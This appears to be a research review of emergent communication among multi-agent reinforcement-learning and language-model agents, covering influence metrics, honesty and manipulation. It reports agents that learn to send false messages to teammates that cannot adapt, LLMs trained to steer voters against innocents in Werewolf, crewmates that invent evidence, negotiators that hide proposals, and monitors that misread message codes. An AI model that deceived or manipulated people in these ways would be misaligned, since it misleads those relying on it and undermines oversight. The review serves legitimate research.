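### Reading the causal-influence figures

Lowe and colleagues also measured causal influence directly, over 1,000 test games. Their published averages for the three sizes of game are 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303, all of which exceed the maximum possible mutual information between a message and an action. With two actions, that maximum is 0.693. The averages are easy to misread as showing a strong influence that grows with the number of actions.

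The paper reports each average with its minimum possible value, the natural logarithm of the number of messages. Only the amount above this minimum reflects any influence.

| Game | Messages | Reported minimum | Reported average | Excess | Highest possible influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 0.693 |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 1.386 |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 2.079 |

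Messages therefore had slight influence in the smallest games and no detectable influence in the largest. Of the 2×2 test games, 89.3% were within 2% of the minimum. Agents may have listened in the other 10.7%. If those games accounted for the whole excess over the minimum, the message's influence in them would have averaged about 0.2 nats.

The algorithm printed in the paper would not produce these figures. If the message has no effect, p(a | m) equals p(a) and every logarithm in step 5 is zero, so the result is zero too. An offset of exactly the reported size would arise if the calculation weighted every message equally and omitted a factor of p(m) from the numerator inside the logarithm, but this explanation is a guess.

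Equal weights would improve on the printed version, which weights each message by how likely the sender is to choose it in the game at hand. If the sender always sends the same symbol in a given game, the formula gives zero influence for that game, however strongly the listener would have reacted to a different symbol. Anyone who reuses the measure should check both the weights and the baseline.

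### What a predictive message says about honesty

The messages in the scrambled games were neither honest nor dishonest. On the working definition, honesty involves saying what one believes under the convention the listener uses, and here no listener had a convention or ever received the messages. Nothing in training rewarded an agent for sending an accurate message either. The symbols still predict actions, roughly as a blush predicts embarrassment. An overseer could therefore compile a fairly accurate dictionary by translating each symbol as the action that most often follows it, and might mistakenly report that the agents usually tell the truth about their plans.

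A monitor who saw the agents' messages but not the payoffs could still use them to predict what the agents would do. But the link between message and action came from a detail of the architecture, and it nearly vanished when the designers changed that detail. A monitor who mistook the link for a habit of truthfulness would have no grounds for expecting it to survive a redesign, or further training in which the messages began to affect rewards.

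### Recommendations, and an objection

Lowe and colleagues recommend using several measures together. They advise researchers to always check whether a channel raises reward by training agents from scratch with and without it. Switching off the channel after training is a poor test, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. They also recommend always measuring causal influence and, more generally, changing the message and the state in turn to see how each affects the other. They consider message entropy a metric of little value, since an agent that always repeats one symbol has low entropy. If all the weights on an agent's message inputs are zero, the agent is certainly ignoring messages. Nonzero weights don't prove that it is listening, since in their own games those weights were about as large as the weights on the payoffs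 even though the agents ignored the messages.

In their 2020 survey, Lazaridou and Baroni describe high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. This is too strong for the one-step version of the measure, which Lowe and colleagues acknowledge misses any effect after the listener's next action.

Peters (2025) raises a different objection in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, arguing that causal influence captures only whether a listener follows orders. If a listener considers a message, judges it irrelevant or wrong, and carries on as before, the causal influence is zero, just as it would be if the listener had never read the message. The objection is weaker if the listener rejects some messages and acts on others, because its behaviour then varies with the message. But it matters for honesty, because the measure can't distinguish a listener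 that has rightly learned to distrust a liar from one that never reads messages. Peters also complains that the field still has no common set of metrics.

### The measures in 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports that complaint. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) still uses context independence to evaluate its learned symbols, and *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* applies a form of speaker consistency to language models. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) makes causal influence a training objective. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) supplements reward with other measures, including how often the outcome met the sender's intention, which in one experiment rose from 56% after 100 episodes to 98% after 10,000.

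Papers sometimes reuse the name of a measure but not its definition. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines speaker consistency as the similarity between the messages an agent sends about the same type of event. An agent that always sent the same message would get a perfect score under this definition but zero under Lowe and colleagues' definition.

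The idea of intervening has lasted better than any single formula. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) changes the state, checks whether the sender signals, and measures whether the listener's actions shift towards the new state. Researchers now also use the scrambled-message test on language models that exchange their networks' internal numerical states instead of text. They usually replace a message with one the sender produced for a different question, which keeps the format realistic. *Draft-KV* (2026) uses such swaps to separate the value of a message's content from the value of having the channel at all.

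Some of these listeners clearly use the messages they receive. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), one receiver answered 8.6% of questions correctly without a message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a message meant for another question. In another test, the receiver did worse with the wrong message than with none. A dishonest sender could therefore harm such a listener, but could not harm the agents in the matrix games because they ignored the messages.

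Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapt measures of signalling, listening and causal influence to latent channels. On a set of school mathematics problems, adding the channel lowered a small model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point, but the content of the messages affected the receiver much more. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and a message about the right problem recovered 5.17 of those points. The receiver did about as well with a message it had generated itself, so, as in the matrix games, the sender may have told it little that it couldn't have worked out alone. A large shift in the receiver's predictions also did not imply a gain in accuracy. The samples were small, with at most 100 problems per test.

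*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) returns to matrix games, with language models as the players. The models could send only ten numbers before acting. Buscemi and colleagues computed the mutual information between the most frequent number in a message and the recipient's action, which is essentially instantaneous coordination. They calculated it separately for each model, game and pair of assigned personalities, so that changing payoffs could not hide a response. To judge significance, they compared each result with those obtained after randomly reassigning messages among runs.

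In Buscemi and colleagues' single-round games, the recipient's action depended significantly on the message in 21 of 60 testable cases. This fell to 0 of 53 when a random-number generator supplied the numbers. But when the models were asked to output random numbers, with no mention of communicating, the count was 23 of 57, about the same as for deliberate messages. Recipients seem to have responded to numbers that nobody had asked the sender to use as a message, whereas listeners in Lowe and colleagues' games ignored information that the messages did carry.

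The evidence for that response is weaker than a swap would provide, because Buscemi and colleagues did not alter the messages within a game. The agent that wrote first saw its own numbers again before acting, along with the other agent's reply. If its numbers influenced both its action and the reply, the two would be related even if the agent ignored the reply.

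## Rewarding influence in the Cleanup and Harvest games

Agents that share a channel often keep babbling, meaning that senders emit random symbols and listeners ignore them. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve this problem by rewarding a sender whenever its message changed what a listener was about to do. They also argued that this influence must help the listener. If they are right, a high influence score would be evidence that a sender is not misleading its listeners, which none of the measures discussed so far has provided.

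### The games and the channel

In both games, five agents move around a grid, see only the area near them, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Agents can also fire a beam, which subtracts 1 from their own reward and 50 from the reward of anyone it hits. Each agent gains in the short run by letting others clean the river or limit their picking, but all of them do better if all cooperate.

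At every step, each agent also emits one symbol, which the others receive at the next step. The agent's network has separate output layers for actions and symbols. The action layer learns only from the game reward, e. The symbol layer learns from αe + βc, where c is the influence reward and α and β are weights that the experimenters choose.

### How the influence reward works

The calculation requires access to the listener's network, and it varies the message in the same way as Lowe and colleagues' causal-influence test. It holds fixed the listener's situation z, which consists of what it sees and what its network remembers, and replaces the message m that the sender actually sent with others it could have sent. Averaging the listener's action probabilities over all the possible messages, weighted by how likely the sender was to choose each, gives p(a | z), the listener's behaviour when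 it doesn't know which message was sent. The reward measures how far p(a | m, z), the probabilities given the actual message, are from this average. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the sender's reward adds it up over all listeners j:

c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | m, zⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | zⱼ) ], where D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

The divergence is zero if the message made no difference. Suppose a listener cleans the river with probability 0.9 after "0" and 0.1 after "1". If the sender is equally likely to send either, the average probability of cleaning is 0.5, and the sender earns 0.531 bits for each message. If the sender chooses "0" 95% of the time in this situation, the average is 0.86. The sender then earns only 0.01 bits for a "0", because it barely raises the probability of cleaning above the average, and 2.11 bits for the rare "1".

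The sender's average reward in the second case is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 2.11, or about 0.115 bits. This is the mutual information between the message and the listener's action in that situation. To see why, start from the definition:

I(A; M | z) = Σ p(m, a | z) log [ p(m, a | z) / (p(m | z) p(a | z)) ]

Since p(m, a | z) = p(m | z) p(a | m, z), the factor p(m | z) cancels inside the logarithm, leaving Σ p(m | z) D_KL[ p(a | m, z) ‖ p(a | z) ], the average divergence over the messages the sender might send. Averaging this over states gives the mutual information conditional on the state, which Lowe and colleagues' causal-influence algorithm is also meant to estimate. Jaques and colleagues reward the divergence for each message instead of the average, so that the sender can learn which of its messages had an effect.

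The formula for the influence reward includes neither the truth of the message nor the listener's payoff. The sender earns the same reward for getting the listener to clean the river even if cleaning it was a mistake.

### What the agents learned

Jaques and colleagues searched over many training settings and reported the best one for each method, with five runs each. These are the group's total rewards at the end of training:

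| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |

The agents in the first row had no message channel, so the first two rows are not directly comparable. Jaques and colleagues therefore also trained agents that had the channel but learned to use it from the game's reward alone. The agents with the influence reward learned faster and earned significantly more for most of the training in both games. In Cleanup, the best value of α was zero, so the symbol layer learned only from influence.

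Total reward can be misleading in *Harvest* because a group can earn a high total when one agent never learns to collect apples, which makes it easier for the others to avoid overharvesting. Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs, but they also weighted total reward by how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents scored higher on that measure too. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a Utrecht University master's thesis, tested a reward that combined influence-like motivation with curiosity in the same two games. It found no conclusive evidence of an effect, but it used a different learning algorithm and did not tune the settings.

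The influence reward also made the symbols more closely related to the sender's own actions. The listener's next action depended noticeably on the symbol only at moments of high influence. These were uncommon, since an agent's influence exceeded its own mean in fewer than 10% of timesteps. Jaques and colleagues conclude that listeners respond to a sender selectively, when doing so benefits them.

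That is plausible, but the figure doesn't establish it. In the example above, the listener follows the same rule at every step, yet the sender's influence exceeds its mean only in the 5% of steps when the sender uses the rare symbol. Sparse influence can therefore come from a sender that rarely sends unexpected messages, even if the listener always takes its messages into account.

Jaques and colleagues compared 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds to find out whether listeners benefited from messages. Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests that the messages were useful, with stronger evidence in Cleanup. But good training settings could make agents both better at collecting apples and more responsive to messages, which would produce a correlation even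 if the messages didn't help. Comparing the rewards of the same kind of agent with and without the channel would measure the benefit directly.

### Why influence might have to help the listener

The theoretical argument doesn't depend on that correlation. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent can influence others through its actions without helping them, for example by standing in a doorway so that others have to take a different route. Messages are different because a listener can ignore them without penalty. The listener's action layer learns only from the listener's own reward, so it should respond to a message only if doing so increases that reward. A sender rewarded for influence must therefore offer useful information.

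For this to work, the listener has to keep learning. A network with fixed weights will keep responding to a symbol in the way that once earned reward, whatever the symbol now indicates. The listener also has to meet the sender repeatedly and adapt faster than the sender can find new ways to exploit it. Jaques and colleagues' agents largely met these conditions, since they all learned together over a very large number of steps. The listener also received the symbols in a fixed order, so it could learn to ignore one sender and respond to another.

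Jaques and colleagues acknowledge the second condition. They write that in repeated interaction there is "no advantage to the speaker for communicating unreliable information", because a liar would lose its influence over time. They add that this may not hold in one-shot encounters, where a listener can't learn from having been misled. The same problem arises if senders can change their identities, or if each listener meets a sender only a few times.

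Even if all the conditions hold, many messages can still be false, because a listener will keep heeding messages that help on average. In the two-state game from the first section, a listener that takes messages at face value gains 0.2 per round from a sender whose messages are false 30% of the time, so it has no reason to stop listening. A sender that gains from lying could remove much of this benefit before the listener would do better by ignoring it.

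Listeners can also benefit from heeding a message without benefiting from the channel itself. Suppose an agent in Harvest learned to emit a certain symbol before firing its beam at anyone who stayed near its apples. Listeners would be wise to leave when they saw the symbol, and the sender would score highly on influence. But the listeners might have been better off if the agent had no way to threaten them. Jaques and colleagues do not report a code like this, but their argument doesn't exclude one.

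The Cleanup experiment is also a weak test of the argument, because with α at zero the symbol layer was not rewarded for the sender's own apples, so training gave it no incentive to misdirect a competitor. A stronger test would use a sender that gains directly from its listeners' mistakes.

### A liar among agents that could not learn

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2021), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built such a sender. They first trained a cooperative team to exchange messages, in the form of lists of numbers, while moving around a grid. In two of the tasks, six agents had to cover as much ground as possible, with a reward for each newly visited cell. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without getting in each other's way. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one team member with an agent that learned to maximise only its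 own reward.

The other agents did not learn during this stage, because Blumenkamp and Prorok held their networks fixed. Only afterwards did they let the team resume training. The average returns were:

| | Coverage | Coverage of one half of the map | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agent, unable to send messages | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Self-interested agent, able to send messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
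| Self-interested agent, after the team resumed training | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Team member, before the self-interested agent arrived | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Team member, receiving its messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Team member, after the team resumed training | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

Messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks, and it did much better than the team members it was misleading. Its influence was large and clearly harmful to the listeners. To show its messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what the sender had seen. When they applied the decoder to the self-interested agent's messages, it produced a false map of the cells that agent had visited, or a false goal. A second decoder, trained on what agents had worked out from all the messages they received, showed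 that the agents' picture of the covered area was also wrong.

The decoder gives better evidence of falsehood than any mutual information could, because it captures the convention that the listeners were using. This method works only because the team had settled on a convention before the self-interested agent arrived. That agent had no explicit goal of deceiving anyone. It ignored the others' rewards, and false messages helped it get more of what they were all competing for. When Blumenkamp and Prorok put it in a separate half of the map, with nothing to compete over, the ability to send messages made no difference.

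The result does not refute Jaques and colleagues' argument, because these listeners could not adapt. Once the team could learn again, it recovered most of its losses, and the self-interested agent's average return fell below what it had earned when it could not send messages at all. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides at the same time to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a liar that also kept adapting could keep its advantage.

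The attack also relied on unusually detailed information about the teammates. During training, the algorithm computed through the teammates' networks how the self-interested agent's messages changed the probabilities of their actions, and it used this to update the agent. An agent that could only observe its teammates' actions would probably have found it harder to learn to manipulate them. Still, many deployed systems have fixed weights between updates, and on this evidence they can't rely on the protection that Jaques and colleagues describe.

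### Rewarding both sides for using the channel

An influence reward also does little if the listener never begins to respond. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) therefore changed the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce, for both speaker and listener. They added a term that favours positive signalling to the speaker's loss and one that favours positive listening to the listener's.

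For the speaker, they start from the mutual information between its message M and its history x, which covers everything it has seen and done:

I(M; x) = H(M) − H(M | x)

This is high if the speaker uses all its symbols about equally often overall but chooses predictably in any given situation. Maximising it directly worked badly. Eccles and colleagues suspect that the speaker gets stuck in one nearly deterministic code, with no gradual path to a better one. They therefore give the second term a target value instead of pushing it to zero:

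L_signalling = −E[ λ H(M) − (H(M | x) − H_target)² ]

Here λ is a weight, and H_target is typically about half the maximum entropy. The loss therefore encourages the speaker to leave some randomness in its messages. With five symbols and a target of 0.8 nats, each message carries about 0.8 nats when the loss is at its minimum, which is half the most it could carry.

For the listener, a second set of predictions estimates what it would do if it had the same history x′ without any messages. The loss rewards a gap between the two:

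L_listening = −Σ | π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′) |

where π gives the listener's actual action probabilities and π̄ the predictions without messages.

In their first task, the speaker and the listener each saw a different handwritten digit, and both earned 1 if the listener named the sum. Without communication, the listener can be right only a tenth of the time. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find a treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but couldn't reach it, and the other could reach it but not easily find it. Eccles and colleagues ran each version 50 times and counted the runs that clearly beat what agents could achieve without communicating:

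| Training | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0% | 28% |
| With the listening loss | 88% | 64% |
| With the signalling loss | 98% | 84% |
| With both losses | 100% | 94% |

They also tried rewarding the speaker for influence, as Jaques and colleagues had. This produced no successful runs on the digit sums and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. They argue that, when the listener's habits are fixed, the message that influences it most does not depend on the digit the speaker sees. A speaker can maximise its influence by choosing at random between two symbols that provoke different reactions. The reward favours informative messages only if the listener learns to ignore random symbols, and in these runs the speaker never gained any influence.

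The listening loss has a drawback outside cooperative games. Jaques and colleagues' argument depends on the listener responding only when this improves its own reward in the game. Eccles and colleagues' listener is also rewarded simply for responding, so it is less free to ignore a message. Eccles and colleagues recognise that both losses could make an agent easier to exploit when interests conflict, but suggest that this may matter less because the losses are mainly needed to get communication started.

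One of their tests shows how such exploitation could work. Partway through a Treasure Hunt episode, they replaced the finder's messages with a constant symbol that usually indicated a particular tunnel. The symbol no longer depended on where the treasure was, but in a typical run the other agent still reached that tunnel after about 36 steps, compared with 101 when they left the messages unchanged.

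### When a measure becomes the target

Lowe and colleagues devised their tests of signalling and listening to detect communication. If designers train agents to score well on such a test, a high score mainly shows that the training worked. A speaker could satisfy the signalling loss by reporting its own position when the listener needs the treasure's location, or by sending false reports in a perfectly consistent code. Eccles and colleagues warn that most behaviour that maximises their two measures earns little reward. They instead judge success by comparing their agents' reward with that of agents that have no channel, which keeps the evaluation separate from what the extra losses encourage.

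Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *PMIC* that agents can coordinate closely on a poor joint strategy, and that maximising the mutual information between their behaviours can then prevent them from finding a better one. Their method instead increases mutual information when it accompanies good results and reduces it when it accompanies bad ones. This discourages unproductive coordination but doesn't ensure honesty, since a team could get good results with a code that misleads outsiders.

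Researchers have since trained language models with rewards for influence. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes the final vote. The reward was higher when more of the other players voted for an innocent player chosen by the Minion and fewer voted for the werewolf. All five models improved at this. The share of votes cast for the chosen player rose by 2.1% for the least successful model and by 28.7% for the most successful, which also raised the werewolf team's win rate by 48%.

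Here the reward encourages influence that, by design, harms honest voters. In the paper's comparison of several games, the other players were pretrained models that did not learn. If the voters did not learn either, they could not learn to be wary of the Minion. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward for persuasion can increase influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. They recommend also checking whether the speaker understands the situation and whether its influence serves a legitimate goal.

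An obvious remedy is to reward a speaker only when it moves listeners towards the truth. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a version of the game Among Us, where crewmates must identify an imposter who is killing them. Between messages, the program asked each crewmate whom it would vote for. A speaker's reward was the resulting change in the total probability that living crewmates gave to the true imposter:

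r = B_after − B_before, where B = Σ p(true imposter)

The sum in B runs over the living crewmates. Combined with training to recognise the imposter, this reward doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, although most of the gain came from the recognition training. The crewmates often accused the right player and cited relevant evidence, but Sarkar and colleagues found that they sometimes invented evidence to persuade the others to eject the imposter. The reward depended on whether listeners reached the right conclusion, so a made-up sighting of the real imposter could earn as much as a genuine one.

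## A guessing game in which information transfer harms one side

A crewmate in Sarkar and colleagues' game gains when the other crewmates understand it, but being understood harms some senders. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) built a guessing game in which the experimenter can set the conflict between sender and listener anywhere from none to total, and recorded both players' losses. In some versions, the listener learned nearly everything it needed, but the sender would have done better with no channel.

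### Two targets on a circle

Each player has a target point on a circle. The sender's target is random, and the listener's is b degrees further round. The experimenters choose b, which they call the bias. The sender sees its own target and sends one message. The listener sees only the message, not its own target, and picks a point on the circle. Each player's loss is the angle, from 0° to 180°, between the chosen point and that player's target.

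At a bias of 0°, the players share a target, so they have no conflict. At 180°, their targets are on opposite sides of the circle and their losses always add up to 180°, so one player can reduce its loss only by increasing the other's.

Without a channel, each player's expected loss is 90° whatever the bias, because the listener's choice is independent of the targets. This baseline follows from geometry, so finding it doesn't require training a second set of agents. Since the messages are the listener's only source of information about the targets, they must have carried information if either player's average loss is above or below 90°.

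Both players were small neural networks, and each trained for 480,000 rounds to reduce only its own loss. In the first version of the game, the sender chose one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried seven biases, from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. For each bias, they tested 100 combinations of training settings to find the lowest total loss.

The lowest total rose roughly in proportion to the bias. At 120° the transfer of information was erratic and negligible, and at 180° the messages were uninformative after some early instability. These results agree with the economists Crawford and Sobel's theorem that cheap talk can convey less as interests diverge. They also show that self-interested networks can learn to communicate without an added incentive, such as Jaques and colleagues' influence reward, if their interests overlap enough.

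Total loss is a misleading measure of how much information got through when one compares different biases, although Noukhovitch and colleagues treat a lower total as a sign of more information. A listener that knew the sender's target exactly would work out its own target and pick it, so its loss would be 0° and the sender's would equal the bias. With perfect information, the total would therefore be 0° at a bias of 0° and 120° at a bias of 120°. At a bias of 180°, the total is the same however much the listener knows. Some of the rise in total loss comes from the game's design, so the two players' separate losses are safer evidence.

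### Communication and manipulation

In a second version, the sender's message was a real number instead of a symbol. The sender's network set the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the message was a random draw from it. Total losses were lower than with symbols, which suggested a better channel.

The separate losses, however, showed that the listener came close to its own target at biases of 120° and 150°, while the sender's loss was usually close to the bias and therefore well above 90°. An uninformative message would have reduced the sender's loss, but the sender failed to find one even though it was trained to reduce that loss. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that the listener was reading the target from the message "despite the sender's best efforts".

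They borrow a distinction from research on animal signals. Information transfer counts as communication only if both sides gain from it. If either the sender or the listener gains at the other's expense, it is manipulation. "Manipulation" is a little odd for a listener that only uses what the sender gives away, such as a predator that finds its prey by its mating call.

The table works through some possible outcomes at a bias of 120°.

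| What the listener does | Listener's loss | Sender's loss | Total | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses without a channel | 90° | 90° | 180° | 16,200 |
| Always picks its own target | 0° | 120° | 120° | 14,400 |
| Always picks the midpoint between the targets | 60° | 60° | 120° | 7,200 |
| Picks the midpoint in one round in ten and otherwise guesses | 87° | 87° | 174° | 15,138 |

The total error is 120° whether the listener picks its own target or the midpoint. Compared with having no channel, the first choice leaves the sender 30° worse off, and the second leaves each player 30° better off. Only the listener's use of the messages differs, so the messages and their mutual information with the targets could be identical in both cases.

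Noukhovitch and colleagues propose requiring that both players do better than they would without the channel. They also suggest choosing among training settings by the sum of the squared losses, where researchers had often used total reward. For any given total loss, this sum is smallest when the two losses are equal, so it favours the midpoint (7,200) over the listener's own target (14,400).

Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that the sum of squares has limits. In the table, it ranks exploitation of the sender above having no channel and above the weak code in the last row, from which both players gain slightly. At any bias below about 127°, a fully exploited sender and a perfectly informed listener score better than two players with no channel. With real-number messages, even the run the heuristic selected could be manipulative. They therefore advise researchers to check each player's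 loss and plot the results for every combination of settings.

The paper's plots show that players using symbols usually shared the losses fairly evenly. When players used real numbers, the sender's loss tended to exceed the listener's by about the whole bias, and at 120° and 150° very few combinations left the sender better off than having no channel. Another design that used real numbers produced communication with little manipulation, and a few of the symbol runs were manipulative, so real numbers are not in themselves the cause. As in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games, details of the network design had a large effect on what the messages revealed.

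The mutual-benefit test can also pass one-sided outcomes when the bias is low. If the bias is 60° and the listener always hits its own target, the sender's loss is 60°. This outcome passes because the loss is below the 90° expected under silence, even though the listener has won everything the two were competing over. An even split would give each a loss of 30°. Whether the listener has exploited the sender depends on whether the baseline is silence or an even split.

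### A negotiator that hid its proposals

Noukhovitch and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment that seemed to show that self-interested agents can't learn to use cheap talk. In Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has private values for the three items. The agents take turns proposing a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

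Cao and colleagues varied what the agents could see. With a proposal channel, each saw the other's proposed division, which was binding if accepted. With a linguistic channel, they exchanged strings of arbitrary symbols and the proposals stayed hidden, so an agent had to accept or refuse an offer it couldn't see. Other pairs had both channels or neither. Some agents earned only the value of their own items, while others shared the combined reward. The figures are the joint reward as a fraction of the maximum:

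| | Proposals | Symbols | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agents | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Agents that shared the reward | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Self-interested agents gained from seeing proposals but not from exchanging symbols. Their messages consisted mostly of one repeated symbol, and the agents randomly alternated in taking all the items. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They also suspected that playing each game only once was part of the problem, because an agent could not punish a partner for misleading it.

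Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce the result for symbols, despite several weeks of work and help from the original authors. They describe the original outcome as a fairly even but unstable split, which is how it would look on average if the agents alternated in taking everything. In their own runs, one agent took nearly everything, as it did with no channel. The agent that moved first won, whereas the other agent had won in the original no-channel runs.

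They then tested whether the symbols were too hard to learn. Instead of sending a string of symbols, each agent chose which parts of its actual proposal to reveal and which to mask. Revealing everything required only three yes-or-no choices, so it should have been easy to learn. The rewards did not change. The weaker agent tended to reveal its proposals, but the dominant one masked all of its own.

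The dominant agent had good reason to do so, because its partner had learned to accept any offer unseen, and the dominant agent earned less when proposals were visible. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that it had learned not to communicate, which explains the result better than a failure to learn. This also makes the case hard to classify as dishonest. The dominant agent sent no false messages, and its blank ones carried no information, but it kept its partner ignorant of a fact that would have changed the partner's decision.

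If this explanation is right, agents should start communicating once staying silent no longer benefits them. Noukhovitch and colleagues changed the rules so that a game ended only when one agent's proposal matched the other's previous one. Agents that couldn't see each other's proposals now struggled to agree, and both did badly without a channel. With the symbol channel, both earned more. The total reward was still low and the learning somewhat chaotic, but this time the self-interested agents had learned to use cheap talk.

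### What to compare the channel with

The new rule made the channel worthwhile partly by making silence worse. A large benefit from communication may therefore reflect a harsh penalty for failing to coordinate rather than especially good messages.

The same caution applies to negotiations between language models. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models buy resources from a common pool for their own private projects. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, both earned nothing. In the scenarios with the most conflict, messages raised the pair's joint reward from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best possible. Much of this gain probably came from avoiding the penalty, since pairs stayed within the supply in 69.5% of rounds with messages but only 21.8% of rounds without them.

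Joint efficiency also doesn't show which agent gained. Yao and colleagues designed these scenarios so that both agents could earn the same amount if each had the pool to itself, and the best joint reward was about equal to that amount. One agent could therefore take its own maximum and leave the other with nothing, and the pair would still score close to 100%. Applying Noukhovitch and colleagues' test would require each agent's reward with and without messages.

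For language models, it is unclear what counts as "no channel", because any text in a prompt can affect what a model does. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) studied how messages affected the chance that a model would change its action from one round to the next. They took recorded games, altered only the current message, and recalculated the probabilities of the model's actions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated text reduced it by 7.4 points, so the real message reduced switching by only about 5.5 points compared with unrelated text. When the same unrelated text appeared as if the partner had written it, switching increased, and the real message reduced switching by 21.1 points compared with that baseline.

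For another model, Falcon 3 7B, plain unrelated text reduced switching slightly more than the partner's message did. These results concern switching, not earnings, but the same problem could affect a measure of listener benefit. In Lorè and colleagues' full games, messages raised average payoffs by 0.40 to 1.04 points per agent per round, depending on the game. The comparison games had no messages, so some of that gain might have come from the presence of extra text. Unrelated text in the partner's format seems the best comparison for testing whether a message's content helped, although such text can also confuse a model and make real messages look better than they are.

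Agents can also rely heavily on a channel that doesn't increase their reward. Lowe and colleagues point out that agents trained without a channel may coordinate through a learned convention instead, and might then earn as much as agents that communicate.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, use a measure that makes listener benefit easier to interpret. In their game the state X is a number between 0 and 1, and the listener tries to choose an action as close to it as possible. The listener's loss is the squared error, so its best action after a message m is the average state given that message, E[X | m]. Without messages, its expected loss is the variance of X. The measure is the share of this loss that the messages remove:

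U = 1 − E[(X − E[X | m])²] / Var(X)

U is 0 if the messages don't help and 1 if they reveal the state. Calvano and colleagues give an example in which mutual information is positive but the messages don't help the listener. The sender uses one message for the two extreme states, 0 and 1, and another for every state in between. After either message the average state is 0.5, the same as without any message, so the listener always takes the same action and U is 0. With 21 equally likely states, the messages carry 0.45 bits of information about the state.

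### Listener benefit and honesty

Listener benefit can't show that a sender meant to inform anyone. In the circular game with real-number messages and a bias of 150°, the listener gained almost 90°, close to the highest possible benefit. A cooperative sender with the same target as the listener could produce the same benefit. But the sender in the biased game lost about 60° by revealing its target, and further training might have taught it to stop. Measuring the sender's loss as well as the listener's benefit therefore helps show whether the communication is likely to last.

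A listener can also gain from a sender that misleads it every time. Suppose the bias is 60° and the listener takes each message as the location of the listener's target, but the sender always sends the location of its own. Every message is false, and the listener misses by 60° every round. Without a channel it would miss by 90° on average, so its benefit is +30°. The sender's loss is zero, so the code also passes the mutual-benefit test. With a bias of 120°, the same lie would leave the listener 30° worse off than having no channel. The sender lies in both cases, so the sign of the benefit depends on how far the lie takes the listener from its target.

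With the bias at 60°, as in Skyrms's game, the listener does better than it would without a message but worse than it would with full knowledge. An honest sender with a poor sensor could also cause the 60° shortfall, so it doesn't prove that the sender lied.

If the listener receives feedback, it can learn to add the missing 60° and hit its target exactly, much as Sobel's employers discount inflated references. Calvano and colleagues examine a listener that knows the sender's current habits and makes such corrections immediately. Their sender wants the listener's action to be higher than the state by a fixed amount, 0.1 or 0.2 in the simulations, and learns by trial and error which messages earn it the most. Over much of the range, the sender keeps switching to messages that the listener associates with higher states, and the listener adjusts its interpretation each time.

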